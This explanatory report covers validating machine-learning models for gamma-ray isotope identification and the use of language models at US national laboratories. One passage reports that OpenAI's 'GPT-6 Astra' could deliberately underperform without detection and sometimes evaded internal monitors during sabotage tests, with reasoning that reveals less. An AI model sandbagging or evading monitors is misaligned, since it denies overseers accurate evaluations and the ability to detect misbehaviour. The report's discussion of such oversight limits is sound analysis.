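*Explaining machine-learning models for gamma-ray detection and identification* (Bandstra, Curtis and colleagues, 2023) compares gradient maps, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on one network. The researchers trained the network on simulated one-second spectra from a sodium iodide detector in city streets, with 20,000 spectra for each of 24 kinds of source and 20,000 of background alone. The simulation tags every count with its origin, so they could compare each explanation with the counts that came from the source.

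Bandstra and colleagues had to adapt the explanation methods, which were designed for photographs. To hide part of a photograph, software can fill it with gray. The counts in a spectrum vary more than a hundredfold, so filling a region with the average value would create a false peak or a hole. They instead filled each hidden region with the typical background, scaled to the region's total count, which disturbed the network's scores the least. Grad-CAM also gave nonsensical maps until they changed its formula.

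| Source | Where its signal is | Gradient methods | LIME and SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium-137 | 662 keV | Both found it | Both found it |
| Thallium-201 | 40–80 keV | Gradient map spread over the whole spectrum; Grad-CAM pointed below 40 keV | Both pointed to 60–80 keV |
| Weapons-grade plutonium, unshielded | 60 keV | Gradient map found it, with stray signals elsewhere | SHAP found it |
| Weapons-grade plutonium, shielded | 350–400 keV | Gradient map found it, with stray signals elsewhere | SHAP found it |

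Bandstra and colleagues suspect that the very high counts at low energies distort the gradients. LIME and SHAP picked out only the upper part of thallium's range, which makes sense because americium and plutonium have strong signals at 60 keV and below. The researchers recommend SHAP because LIME gave nearly the same results but needs more tuning.

They also developed a way to explain why the network ranked one isotope above another. For one spectrum, it assigned 88.5 percent to iodine-131, the correct answer, and 9 percent to barium-133. The main lines of the two isotopes, at 364 and 356 keV, are too close for this detector to separate, so the ordinary explanations for the two looked almost the same. Subtracting what the explanations had in common revealed the influence of a second iodine line at 637 keV, which barium lacks. In another spectrum, the network misidentified xenon-133 as thallium.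 The comparison showed that there were too few counts at 90 to 100 keV for the network to identify xenon, probably because the source was shielded. A developer could respond by adding shielded xenon to the training data.

The study relied on visual inspection of a handful of spectra and did not score the explanation methods over the whole test set. The network identified only 30.9 percent of the test spectra correctly (guessing would give 4 percent), partly because the data set was meant to be difficult. But its confidence was 98.7 percent for the cesium spectrum on which all four explanation methods agreed. An officer would need an explanation most in doubtful cases, and the study provides much less evidence about those.

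### Faults found in networks for real detectors

Later studies used SHAP on measured spectra and found faults in the networks. Lalor and colleagues trained networks on simulated spectra of 32 isotopes and tested them on measurements from handheld detectors. One network identified the isotope correctly in about 75 percent of the measurements from a lanthanum bromide detector, but in only 17 percent of those of potassium-40. In the example they show, SHAP revealed that the network was relying on a peak at 32 keV that comes from the detector's material. The network had confused this peak with X-rays from europium-152.

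The researchers then trained the network further on unlabeled real spectra, adding a penalty for differences between its internal responses to simulated and real spectra. Accuracy rose to about 90 percent overall and to 83 percent for potassium-40, and the explanation moved to the correct line at 1,460 keV. The network's confidence also became more realistic, with the expected calibration error falling from 0.22 to 0.04.

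An earlier PNNL study, *Sim-to-real supervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification* (2024), describes a network that recognized molybdenum-99 only by a line at 140.5 keV. That line comes from technetium-99m, a decay product of molybdenum-99. Hospitals also give technetium-99m to patients by itself, so a network that ignores molybdenum's own line at 739.5 keV could mistake a patient for a molybdenum source.

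Relying on another isotope's line can be correct. *Improving Peak-Based Nuclide Identification in HPGe γ-Spectrometry with Machine Learning and SHAP* (Emmons, Truax and colleagues, 2026) trained models on about 1,600 laboratory spectra from germanium detectors, which separate lines much better than sodium iodide does. To identify niobium-97, the models used its own line and one from zirconium-97. This makes physical sense because niobium-97 has a half-life of only about 72 minutes and usually appears as a decay product of zirconium-97.

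For yttrium-93, the models relied on strontium-91, zirconium-97 and sodium-24, which often appeared in the same samples but do not decay into it. In one sample, these isotopes were present and yttrium-93 was not detected, but the models still reported it. SHAP shows reliance on isotopes that merely occur together in the same way as reliance on isotopes linked by decay, and only someone who knows the decay chains can tell the two apart.

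The same approach works for other detector signals. Neutrons and gamma rays produce pulses that differ mainly in their tails. *SINAPSE* (2026) used SHAP and found that a network for telling the two apart relied mostly on the beginning of the tail.

### How to test an explanation

When an explanation points to the wrong energy, the network or the explanation method may be at fault. Bandstra and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a gradient map ignored the obvious 60 keV line of americium-241, but the network identified americium almost perfectly, so the map was probably wrong. In the potassium case, the network's 17 percent accuracy confirmed that the network itself was wrong.

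An explanation that points to the right energy can also mislead. *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation* (Anderson, Stewart and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that classified spectrograms, which are images of how a signal's frequencies change over time. Experts expected a good explanation to show mostly vertical stripes. Explanations for a version trained only on everyday photographs sometimes showed these stripes, but in those cases the network had classified the spectrogram as "curtains".

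Researchers have developed several tests that don't depend on whether an explanation looks plausible.

In a **deletion test**, testers hide the regions that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the score falls faster than when they hide random regions. The score can also fall because the masked spectrum is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore retrained the network after each deletion. On photographs, several popular methods did no better than a random ranking. Deletion tests also somewhat favor SHAP, because SHAP computes its values by masking.

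In a weight randomization test, testers replace the network's learned weights with random numbers. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that the popular method guided backpropagation failed this test, while plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Yet those two methods missed the thallium signal, so passing is only a minimum requirement. The test would be useful for spectra because subtracting the typical background from a cesium spectrum also makes 662 keV stand out, without any network. Neither Bandstra and colleagues nor Emmons and colleagues report running it.

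Testers can check explanations against data built so that they know the right answer. The tagged counts in the simulated city are one example, though they show where the source's signal is, not which part of it the network used. In a stricter test, testers add a false clue, such as an extra peak in every training spectrum of one isotope, and check whether the explanation reveals it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes such a test on images. The explanations tested were unreliable when the reader did not already know the false clue. A spectroscopist has a better chance of noticing one, because a peak at an energy where the isotope has no line is suspicious whatever caused it.

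Meteorologists' disturbance experiments resemble these tests, but they compare the network's output with theory and need no explanation method.

### Whether explanations improve people's decisions

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still not help an officer. The US defense research agency DARPA ran a program on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, and its last round of user studies involved about 12,700 participants. In *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021), Gunning, Vorm and colleagues report that people preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of reading them could cancel the benefit. Explanations were more useful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases.

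Later trials give less reason to expect people to notice when the AI is wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, for instance toward diagnosing pneumonia in patients over 80. The explanations were heat maps on chest X-rays, which highlighted irrelevant areas when the model was biased.

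| What the clinicians saw | Change from their 73 percent accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

Although the evidence of bias was on the screen, the explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

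Explanations can also increase misplaced trust. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged reviews and answered law-school test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), however, found that among 731 participants solving mazes, explanations reduced blind acceptance when checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze.

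None of these trials involved radiation alarms. The maze result suggests that explanations could help with them, because a trained analyst can quickly check whether a highlighted peak is at 662 keV. An officer who doesn't know the line energies is more like the clinicians looking at heat maps. Bandstra and colleagues expect explanations to help users resolve alarms more efficiently, but they did not test this with users. Anderson and colleagues, who work at four US national laboratories, consider what information to show users of such systems an open question.

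Misplaced trust would be most dangerous when the network identifies a harmless source. A smuggler could hide plutonium next to a medical isotope in a truck. The network might identify only the medical isotope, and the explanation would correctly highlight that isotope's spectral line. An officer convinced by this might release the truck.

### One real source in 100,000 scans

Real sources are so rare that even a very good detector gives mostly false alarms. Suppose one scan in 100,000 contains a dangerous source, the detector catches 95 percent of these, and one harmless scan in 1,000 sets it off. Ten million scans then include 100 dangerous sources, which cause 95 alarms, while the harmless scans cause about 10,000. The share of alarms that are real is:

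95 / (95 + 10,000) = 0.94 percent

An officer who dismissed every alarm would be right more than 99 percent of the time. Detecting all 100 sources would raise the share of true alarms only to 0.99 percent, while reducing false alarms tenfold would raise it to 8.7 percent.

PNNL reduced alarms at US ports by adjusting each monitor to the cargo that passes through it. Alarms fell by an average of 78 percent at seaports and 44 percent at land crossings, according to Nextgov's *Lab reduces false radiation alarms at ports* (2016). In the example, a 78 percent cut in false alarms would raise the share of alarms that are real to about 4 percent, if the new settings still caught as many dangerous sources.

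Officers could also use explanations to filter alarms. If they dismissed 90 percent of the false alarms and 5 percent of the real ones, the share of remaining alarms that are real would rise to 8.3 percent in the original example. This works only if the explanations for false alarms look wrong. When chance produces a few extra counts near 662 keV, the network may report cesium, and the explanation will point to that energy, just as it should for a real cesium source. As developers remove faults like the one with potassium, more of the remaining false alarms will come from chance, and explanations will filter out fewer of them.

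The network's stated confidence also depends on how common sources were in its training data. Bandstra and colleagues trained their network on equal numbers of every class, so its 98.7 percent confidence in cesium applies only where cesium is as common as plain background. If the other 1.3 percent all belongs to background, the spectrum favors cesium by about 76 to 1. In a place where one scan in 100,000 contains cesium, the odds become 76 to 100,000, or about 0.08 percent. Lalor and colleagues call a change in class frequencies "prior shift". Engineers can correct for it if they know the real frequencies, but nobody knows how common smuggled material is.

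### Why random hold-out tests mislead

Anderson and colleagues explain why testing a model on a random held-out part of its data works badly in nonproliferation.

The held-out data may contain almost no events of interest. A random sample of 100,000 scans from the example would contain no dangerous source 37 percent of the time. A detector that never gave an alarm would be 99.999 percent accurate.

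Information from the held-out data can also leak into development. Suppose developers compare 20 versions of a detector on the same 100 held-out sources, and every version has a true detection rate of 80 percent. If their errors are independent, the best version will typically catch about 87 sources by luck, and the developers will report that figure. Leakage can be more direct when measurements overlap. In *Computer vision-based neural networks for radioisotope identification in urban environments*, Bachleda, Minar and colleagues (2026) cut simulated drives into overlapping windows. Consecutive six-second windows that start one second apart share five seconds of data. A random split would have put near copies of the training windows into the test set, so the researchers kept all windows from the same drive on one side of the split.

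Finally, the data change after the test as detectors age, cargo changes and teams work in new places. The PNNL studies show how large the effect can be. Lalor and colleagues trained networks on labeled measurements from the handheld detectors and tested them on a random part of the same data, where accuracy was 100 percent. They attribute this to strong signals from single isotopes and treat it as an upper limit. As with the heat flux data, the figure applies only to further readings from the same measurements. Accuracy in a new campaign could be closer to the figure for networks trained on simulations and tested on measurements, which was about 75 percent.

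Emmons and colleagues tested their best model on a random fifth of the data and then on 123 spectra from more recent work:

| | Share of reported isotopes that were right | Share of isotopes present that it found |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model, random test | 98% | 96% |
| Learned model, recent spectra | 92% | 92% |
| Standard software, recent spectra | 68% | 97% |

On the recent spectra, the learned model gave far fewer false reports than the standard software but missed 8 percent of the isotopes, compared with the software's 3 percent. This may suit a laboratory that reviews every result, but a search for hidden material might need fewer misses, even if that means more false reports. Some of the model's misses were cadmium-109 in samples dominated by silver, a combination present in fewer than 10 of the 1,600 original spectra.

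A better test measures the rates of false alarms and missed sources separately. Ordinary traffic supplies plenty of harmless scans for measuring false alarms. To measure detection, testers can place real sources in vehicles or add simulated source counts to measured backgrounds. With 100 test sources, a measured detection rate of 95 percent is uncertain by about 4 percentage points either way. Testers should also hold out whole sites, detectors or periods instead of random scans. These tests still cover only the sources and shielding that testers thought to include.

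After deployment, operators can watch for changes in the network's output probabilities or in its explanations. *The Development of a Feature-Driven Analytical Approach for Gamma-Ray Spectral Analysis* (2024) uses a measure of feature importance to help detect spectra unlike a model's training data.

### Does a detector need to be interpretable?

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for building models that people can follow directly instead of explaining opaque ones. She points out that an explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, or it could replace the model. It must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. She also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for data with meaningful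 features.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues against a general requirement that AI systems be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because experience showed that it did. Theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong, so requiring explanations may favor a plausible but less accurate system. London asks instead for careful evidence that a system is accurate on a specific task, and for limits that restrict its use to that task.

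Radiation detection allows a direct comparison, because an interpretable method already exists. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) describes a spectrum as a sum of a few typical background shapes, each in a positive amount. A statistical test then checks whether adding the known shape of a source improves the fit enough to justify an alarm. An analyst can see which source shape the method added and how much of it, so the result needs no separate explanation. Bachleda and colleagues compared NMF with neural networks on simulated drives in which the sources were deliberately faint. The share of sources that each method both found and named correctly was:

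| False alarms allowed | NMF | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one an hour | 26% | 30% |
| Fewer than one in four hours | 22% | 17% |
| Fewer than one in eight hours | 20% | 14% |

This supports Rudin at low false-alarm rates, which matter most because sources are rare. But the result depended on the type of source. With up to one false alarm an hour, NMF identified 58 percent of industrial sources and the network 39 percent, while for nuclear material the network identified 31 percent and NMF 21 percent. NMF also needs the right source shapes in its library, and its background shapes stay fixed when conditions change.

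An interpretable model does not guarantee better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes than those who could not, possibly because they had too much information to take in.

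London's standard is easier to meet for reducing nuisance alarms than for detecting sources. Ports can measure false alarms every day, and they could show that the new settings worked without explaining them. Testers can measure detection accuracy only on planted sources, and a smuggler may choose shielding that the testers never tried. The case for interpretability is therefore stronger for missed nuclear sources than for the alarms that officers see. Officers can check an alarm for cesium without understanding the network, by opening the container or measuring it again with a germanium detector.

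A missed source triggers no alarm, so nobody at the border reads an explanation of it. Developers have to look for misses before deployment by planting sources and examining the ones the network overlooks or misidentifies, as Lalor and colleagues did with potassium-40.

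## Language models in national laboratories

A language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can answer almost any question in almost any form. This makes it harder for laboratories to state its uncertainty, explain its answers or specify what it should do than for a model with a narrower task. A radiation detector's network, for example, chooses from a fixed list of isotopes, so testers can count how often it is right. Commercial suppliers also keep many of the strongest language models closed to inspection. Laboratories therefore get their best evidence by checking a language model's output against something outside it, such as a test program, a proof checker or an experiment.

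### What the laboratories use them for

The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine advise the US government. Their *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) lists literature reviews, experiment planning, data analysis and code writing among the uses of foundation models, which include language models. Los Alamos National Laboratory collaborates with OpenAI, and researchers at Sandia National Laboratories have rated ChatGPT on questions in nuclear science.

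Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee is trying out several of these uses. Through an early-access program, it connected AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs, to its Frontier supercomputer. Oscar Hernandez, a senior computer scientist there, told the news site MeriTalk that the laboratory is also exploring AI "co-scientists", which analyze the literature and propose hypotheses. In another project, AI agents are to run a whole workflow. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* describes the project as a way to bring simulation, robotics and maintenance planning into the design of a fusion pilot plant.

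### Open text and closed weights

An answer in open text has no single error to measure, unlike a heat flux prediction, which can be 200 kW/m² too high. The answer may contain eight claims, one of them wrong. Suppose 5 percent of a model's claims are wrong and the errors are independent. Testers will report 95 percent accuracy if they grade each claim separately, but 66 percent if they count an eight-claim answer as right only when every claim is right. Both figures are correct, so anyone reporting uncertainty has to specify whether it applies to individual claims or whole answers.

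Explanations are also harder to judge for language models. Physicists can check an explanation of a spectrum classifier's output against cesium's known line at 662 keV, but they have no such reference for which words in a question a language model should rely on. Engineers cannot fully specify a good answer to a plain-English request, such as those made to the grid tool GridMind, so they have no property to prove. Because one model serves many purposes, its success at summarizing papers does not validate it for writing simulation code.

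Closed models add another obstacle. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and many companies keep them secret. According to the National Academies, proprietary weights, restricted data and closed software often prevent rigorous VVUQ. Some checks suffer more than others:

| Check | What the laboratory needs | With a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers with known ones | Access to the model | Possible, though the training data may have included the test questions |
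| Reading the probability of each word | The model's internal scores | Only if the supplier provides them |
| Examining internal representations | The weights | Only with the supplier's help |
| Repeating a result a year later | The same version of the model | Only if the supplier keeps it available |

The National Academies want laboratories to requalify a model for high-consequence work after any change to it, so a supplier's routine update could invalidate months of testing. They also ask for a dossier on each model's training data, random seeds and software versions, much of which only the supplier could provide. Open weights solve part of the problem, because a laboratory can keep one version, examine it and adapt it with its own data, but the laboratory may still not know what the original training data contained.

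The National Academies conclude that verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) methods like those for traditional simulations "do not exist for, or map directly onto, foundation models". For now, they consider these models suitable for exploratory science, surrogate modeling and advice, but not for control, protection or licensing. Much of their reasoning concerns models that predict physical quantities, such as the flow in a reactor. Engineers can test whether such a model's predictions conserve energy, but they cannot apply that test to a summary of the literature.

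### Three estimates of confidence

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and software picks one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its n tokens:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each token in a 300-token answer has a probability of 99 percent, that exact wording has a probability of only 5 percent, even if every sentence in it is true. Short answers have the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose someone asks for the energy of the cesium line, and the model gives "662 keV" a probability of 50 percent, "0.662 MeV" 30 percent and various wrong values 20 percent. The correct meaning has a total probability of 80 percent, but the most likely wording has only 50 percent. Developers also train models to give answers that people prefer, which can change the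 probabilities for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

Users can instead ask the model how sure it is, which works with any closed model. A reply such as "90 percent" looks like a weather forecaster's probability, but the model generates it the same way as the rest of its text. The figure is not guaranteed to match the token probabilities or the share of the model's answers that are right.

A third method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and group the answers by meaning. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy measures how much they disagree:

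H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is 0 when all ten answers have the same meaning, 0.80 when seven share one meaning, two share another and one has a third, and 2.30 when all ten differ in meaning. Grouping avoids the problem with wording, but it requires judging which answers mean the same, often with another language model. Agreement also measures only consistency. A model that learned a wrong value from its training text may repeat it every time, as the A-Lab's network could do with a wrong compound.

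In *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a review from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Dreslin and Baweja (2025) list entropy measures, ensembles, Bayesian methods and conformal prediction as emerging methods of uncertainty quantification for foundation models. They do not compare how well the methods work. To use conformal prediction with a language model, a laboratory would need a score for each answer and a set of questions with known answers, similar to the questions its staff will ask.

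### Two hundred answers at 90 percent

Suppose a model states 90 percent confidence in each of 200 answers, and experts find that 150 are correct. Its estimated accuracy is 75 percent, give or take about 6 percentage points, so it was overconfident by an estimated 15 points. A well-calibrated model would get about 180 answers right on average, and would get 150 or fewer right only about once in a billion such tests.

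This assumes that the errors are independent. If all 200 answers came from the same ten documents, one misread table could make twenty of them wrong, and the answers would be much weaker evidence.

The Brier score for the 200 answers is 0.21, compared with 0.19 if the model had given a confidence of 75 percent each time. This small difference can understate the cost of acting on the wrong figure. Suppose an expert can check an answer for $50 and an unnoticed error costs $300. By the grid operator's rule, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above about 17 percent. Staff would skip the checks if they relied on the stated error rate of 10 percent, and the 50 errors would cost $15,000, compared with $10,000 for checking all 200 answers.

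Staff could start reading "90 percent" as 75 percent. This would correct the average, but it might be wrong for every kind of question. For example, the 200 answers could include 100 to routine questions, with 95 right, and 100 to specialist questions, with 55 right. The corrected figure would then be 20 points too low for routine questions and 20 points too high for specialist ones.

Staff might sort the questions better by asking the model each one several times and checking whether its answers agree. Suppose the answers nearly always agree for 120 of the 200 questions, and the model is right on 114 of those. Staff could accept these 120 answers with an error rate of about 5 percent and send the other 80 questions, of which the model got only 36 right, to an expert. How well this works depends on the model and the subject, so the laboratory would have to measure it.

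One way to collect the data is to run the model in shadow mode, which the National Academies recommend before a model takes on an operational role. Staff record the model's outputs without acting on them, then compare them with what turns out to be true. If the supplier changes the model, the record no longer describes the version in use.

### Errors in the laboratory's own data

When a laboratory adapts a model with its own data, mistakes in those data become another source of error. *Can AI get the right answer from noisy data?* (Hutterer, 2025) describes statistical tools that Diane Oyen and her colleagues at Los Alamos wrote to help validate publicly available pre-trained models. The tools reveal problems but do not correct them.

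Oyen's team deliberately mislabeled data and measured how much less accurate the model became. Wrong labels did more harm at the extremes of the data than in the middle. For example, if a laboratory has 1,000 inspection records, 10 of which describe a rare kind of crack, and four of those 10 are mislabeled, only 0.4 percent of all the labels are wrong but 40 percent of the labels for the rare crack are. Such errors are often not random, since an unusual crack is easier to mistake for something else. The team found no automatic way to correct a large data set with many mistakes, and Oyen recommends that people check the data points that look unusual.

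The team also removed data from public data sets and varied their uncertainty to find how many samples and input features a model needs to give the right result. Hutterer does not report those numbers. The tools could help a laboratory that adapts a model to sort inspection records. They would not show whether 90 percent confidence in a written answer is justified, because they examine the input data and how much of it a model needs.

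### How analysts respond to stated uncertainty

Good calibration only helps if people use the figures well. Dreslin and Baweja reviewed the research on this for analysts who assess threats from incomplete evidence. They open with an example that involved no AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, faced with conflicting data, mistook an approaching Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down with 290 people on board.

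The studies in the review had mixed results. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) found that intelligence analysts responded slightly more to probabilities in words than to visual displays, but interpreted both inconsistently. Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) found that novices slowed down, thought more analytically and relied less blindly on a model when they saw its uncertainty. Salimzadeh and colleagues (2024) found that people relied on AI more when a task was complex and uncertain, though their reliance was less often justified.

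Other studies in the review measured trust. Siegling (2020) found that people lost less trust after an error if the system had disclosed its uncertainty. Reyes and colleagues (2025) found that a continuous display of uncertainty raised trust for 58 percent of the participants who began with negative attitudes toward AI. More trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. For the 200 answers above, analysts would have made worse decisions if a display had led them to trust the stated 90 percent.

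Dreslin and Baweja report that people benefit most when they learn why a system is uncertain. A forecaster using a weather ensemble can see that its simulations disagree about a storm's track. A language model can generate an explanation for its uncertainty, but that explanation may not describe what made the answer uncertain.

Dreslin and Baweja proposed interviewing analysts at four national laboratories to learn what they need. Participants would describe how they handle uncertainty now and react to model outputs that present it in different ways. In July 2025 the proposal was under ethical review, and the interviews had not begun. Interviews can show which format analysts prefer, but finding out which one leads to better decisions would take a controlled experiment, which Dreslin and Baweja leave to later work.

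### What written reasoning shows

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. An engineer can check these steps like any other argument, by looking for a wrong unit or a formula that does not apply, even if the model did not reach its answer that way. But the steps need to reflect how the model reached its answer if the engineer wants to use them to learn why it gave that answer, or whether it would do the same in another case.

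A model's written reasoning can influence its answer, because the model processes earlier tokens when it produces later ones. But much of the computation takes place inside the network, and the text may leave out something that affected the answer. Researchers can test for such omissions by adding a hint to the prompt. For example, they ask for the failure rate of a valve, then ask again and add that a senior colleague expects 3.2 percent. If the answer changes to 3.2 percent but the written reasoning contains only engineering data, it omits the reason for the change. Testers can run the same kind of test by planting false clues in radiation spectra.

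OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has lower "monitorability" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to detect what the model is doing, here mainly from its chain of thought. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

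These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what the model can do, not how often it does so unprompted. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. But if the flagging system relies partly on written reasoning, some of the decline could come from reasoning that reveals less. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. This finding is more credible because OpenAI sells the model and had little to gain from reporting the weakness.

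A laboratory that tests a language model before adopting it would get misleading results if the model deliberately underperformed, and the model's written reasoning might not reveal that it had.

### What internal representations show

A network's internal representations are the patterns of numbers it produces while it processes text. Researchers can train a small classifier, or "probe", to recognize a property in these patterns, such as whether the model treats a statement as false. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test this, researchers change the pattern and check whether the model's answer changes. If weakening the pattern for "false" makes the model accept statements it used to reject, the pattern probably affects its answers. This is stronger evidence than a written account, but it covers only the properties researchers thought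 to look for.

Only the supplier of a closed model can run such experiments or allow others to. A laboratory can still build a system from parts and test each part separately, as the National Academies suggest. In a retrieval system, one part searches for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Suppose the search finds the right document for 90 of 100 questions, and the model answers 60 of those 90 correctly. Most of the errors then come from the model, so improving the model would help more than improving the search. The reader can also check the answer against the retrieved passage without access to the weights.

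### Testing code from AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve relies on outside checks throughout. The Decoder's *AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's new AI system that autonomously creates better algorithms* describes a loop that works roughly as follows:

1. A scientist supplies a working program and a way to score new versions.
2. Two versions of Gemini, Google's language model, propose changes. One generates many candidates quickly, and the other analyzes them in more depth.
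3. Automatic evaluators score each candidate on measures such as accuracy and speed.
4. An evolutionary algorithm selects the best candidates, and the next round starts from them.

The scientist does not need to know why Gemini proposed a change or how confident it was, because the evaluators score the program itself. The weights can stay closed for the same reason. But the quality of the result depends on the scoring. If the evaluators rewarded speed alone, a program that returned a number without calculating anything would score highest.

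Hernandez's team at Oak Ridge therefore emphasized correctness in the scoring. It also encouraged mixed precision, which means keeping fewer digits in the parts of a calculation that can tolerate it. This saves time and energy but adds rounding error, so the team has to decide how far a result may differ from the original program's.

A program can pass its tests and still be wrong. A candidate that gives a wrong result for one input in 1,000 would pass 1,000 random tests 37 percent of the time. If the search produced 100 such candidates with independent faults, about 37 would pass. A final test on 5,000 fresh inputs would catch each of them more than 99 percent of the time. Comparing a new program with the old one cannot reveal faults they share, and it does not validate the simulation against the real system.

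Oak Ridge requires rigorous testing and expert review before AI-generated code enters a scientific application. Hernandez, a researcher, estimated in an interview with MeriTalk that the team had cut some optimization work from months, or potentially years, to "something like days". The estimate does not cover how much faster the finished programs ran or how long the reviews took.

### Proofs that a computer can check

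Mathematics allows a stricter check than testing. Lean, a programming language for proofs, checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results, whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. OpenAI's mathematical work in 2026 included results with and without this check.

In February, OpenAI attempted the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by research mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Scientific American reported that several solutions to the challenge looked credible at first, but experts soon questioned them. In August, OpenAI published ten further results, all with complete Lean proofs (Quartz, 2026). According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model generated the arguments, while people helped prepare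 the manuscripts and translate the proofs into Lean.

In the next, much larger release, on October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science reports in *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof.

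A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. OpenAI also revised 14 others to repair proofs, clarify assumptions or correct citations. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4 percent of the total, but one day of corrections is too little to estimate how many errors remain.

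OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems in the papers, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Either way, the check came after publication. The proof assistant Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the majority without a Lean proof, which specialists will need time to review. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

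A Lean proof establishes only the formal statement, so people must confirm that this statement matches the claim in the manuscript. If a faulty definition required a number to be above 5 and below 4, Lean would accept a proof of almost anything about such numbers, because none exist. Lean also does not show that a result is new or important. As with the A-Lab's compounds, somebody has to compare the result with what is already on record.

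A correct proof may still be hard to understand. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague could not follow the manuscript on one of their favorite problems. OpenAI published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families.

Outsiders cannot replicate the work because OpenAI has released neither the model nor the prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Sutherland therefore considers the claim that a single agent solved problems from a single prompt unverified. The evidence for the theorems with Lean proofs is unaffected, because anyone can check those proofs without the model.

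It is harder to judge how much to trust the model's next unchecked proof. It would help if OpenAI published the problems that the model failed to solve, as Sutherland wants. Suppose each family answers one problem and all 372 answers are correct. The published manuscripts would be compatible with the model having claimed 400 solutions, of which 93 percent would be right, or 1,000, of which only 37 percent would be.

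### Hypotheses and the time to test them

A proof checker cannot settle most of the hypotheses that national laboratories want to test. The National Academies expect AI to increase the need for physical experiments, because only measurements can show whether a prediction about the real world is right. Scientists also have to judge whether a proposed experiment is safe and whether others can reproduce its results. At Oak Ridge, AI already produces so much that, in Hernandez's words, "we're starting to become the bottleneck in verifying it".

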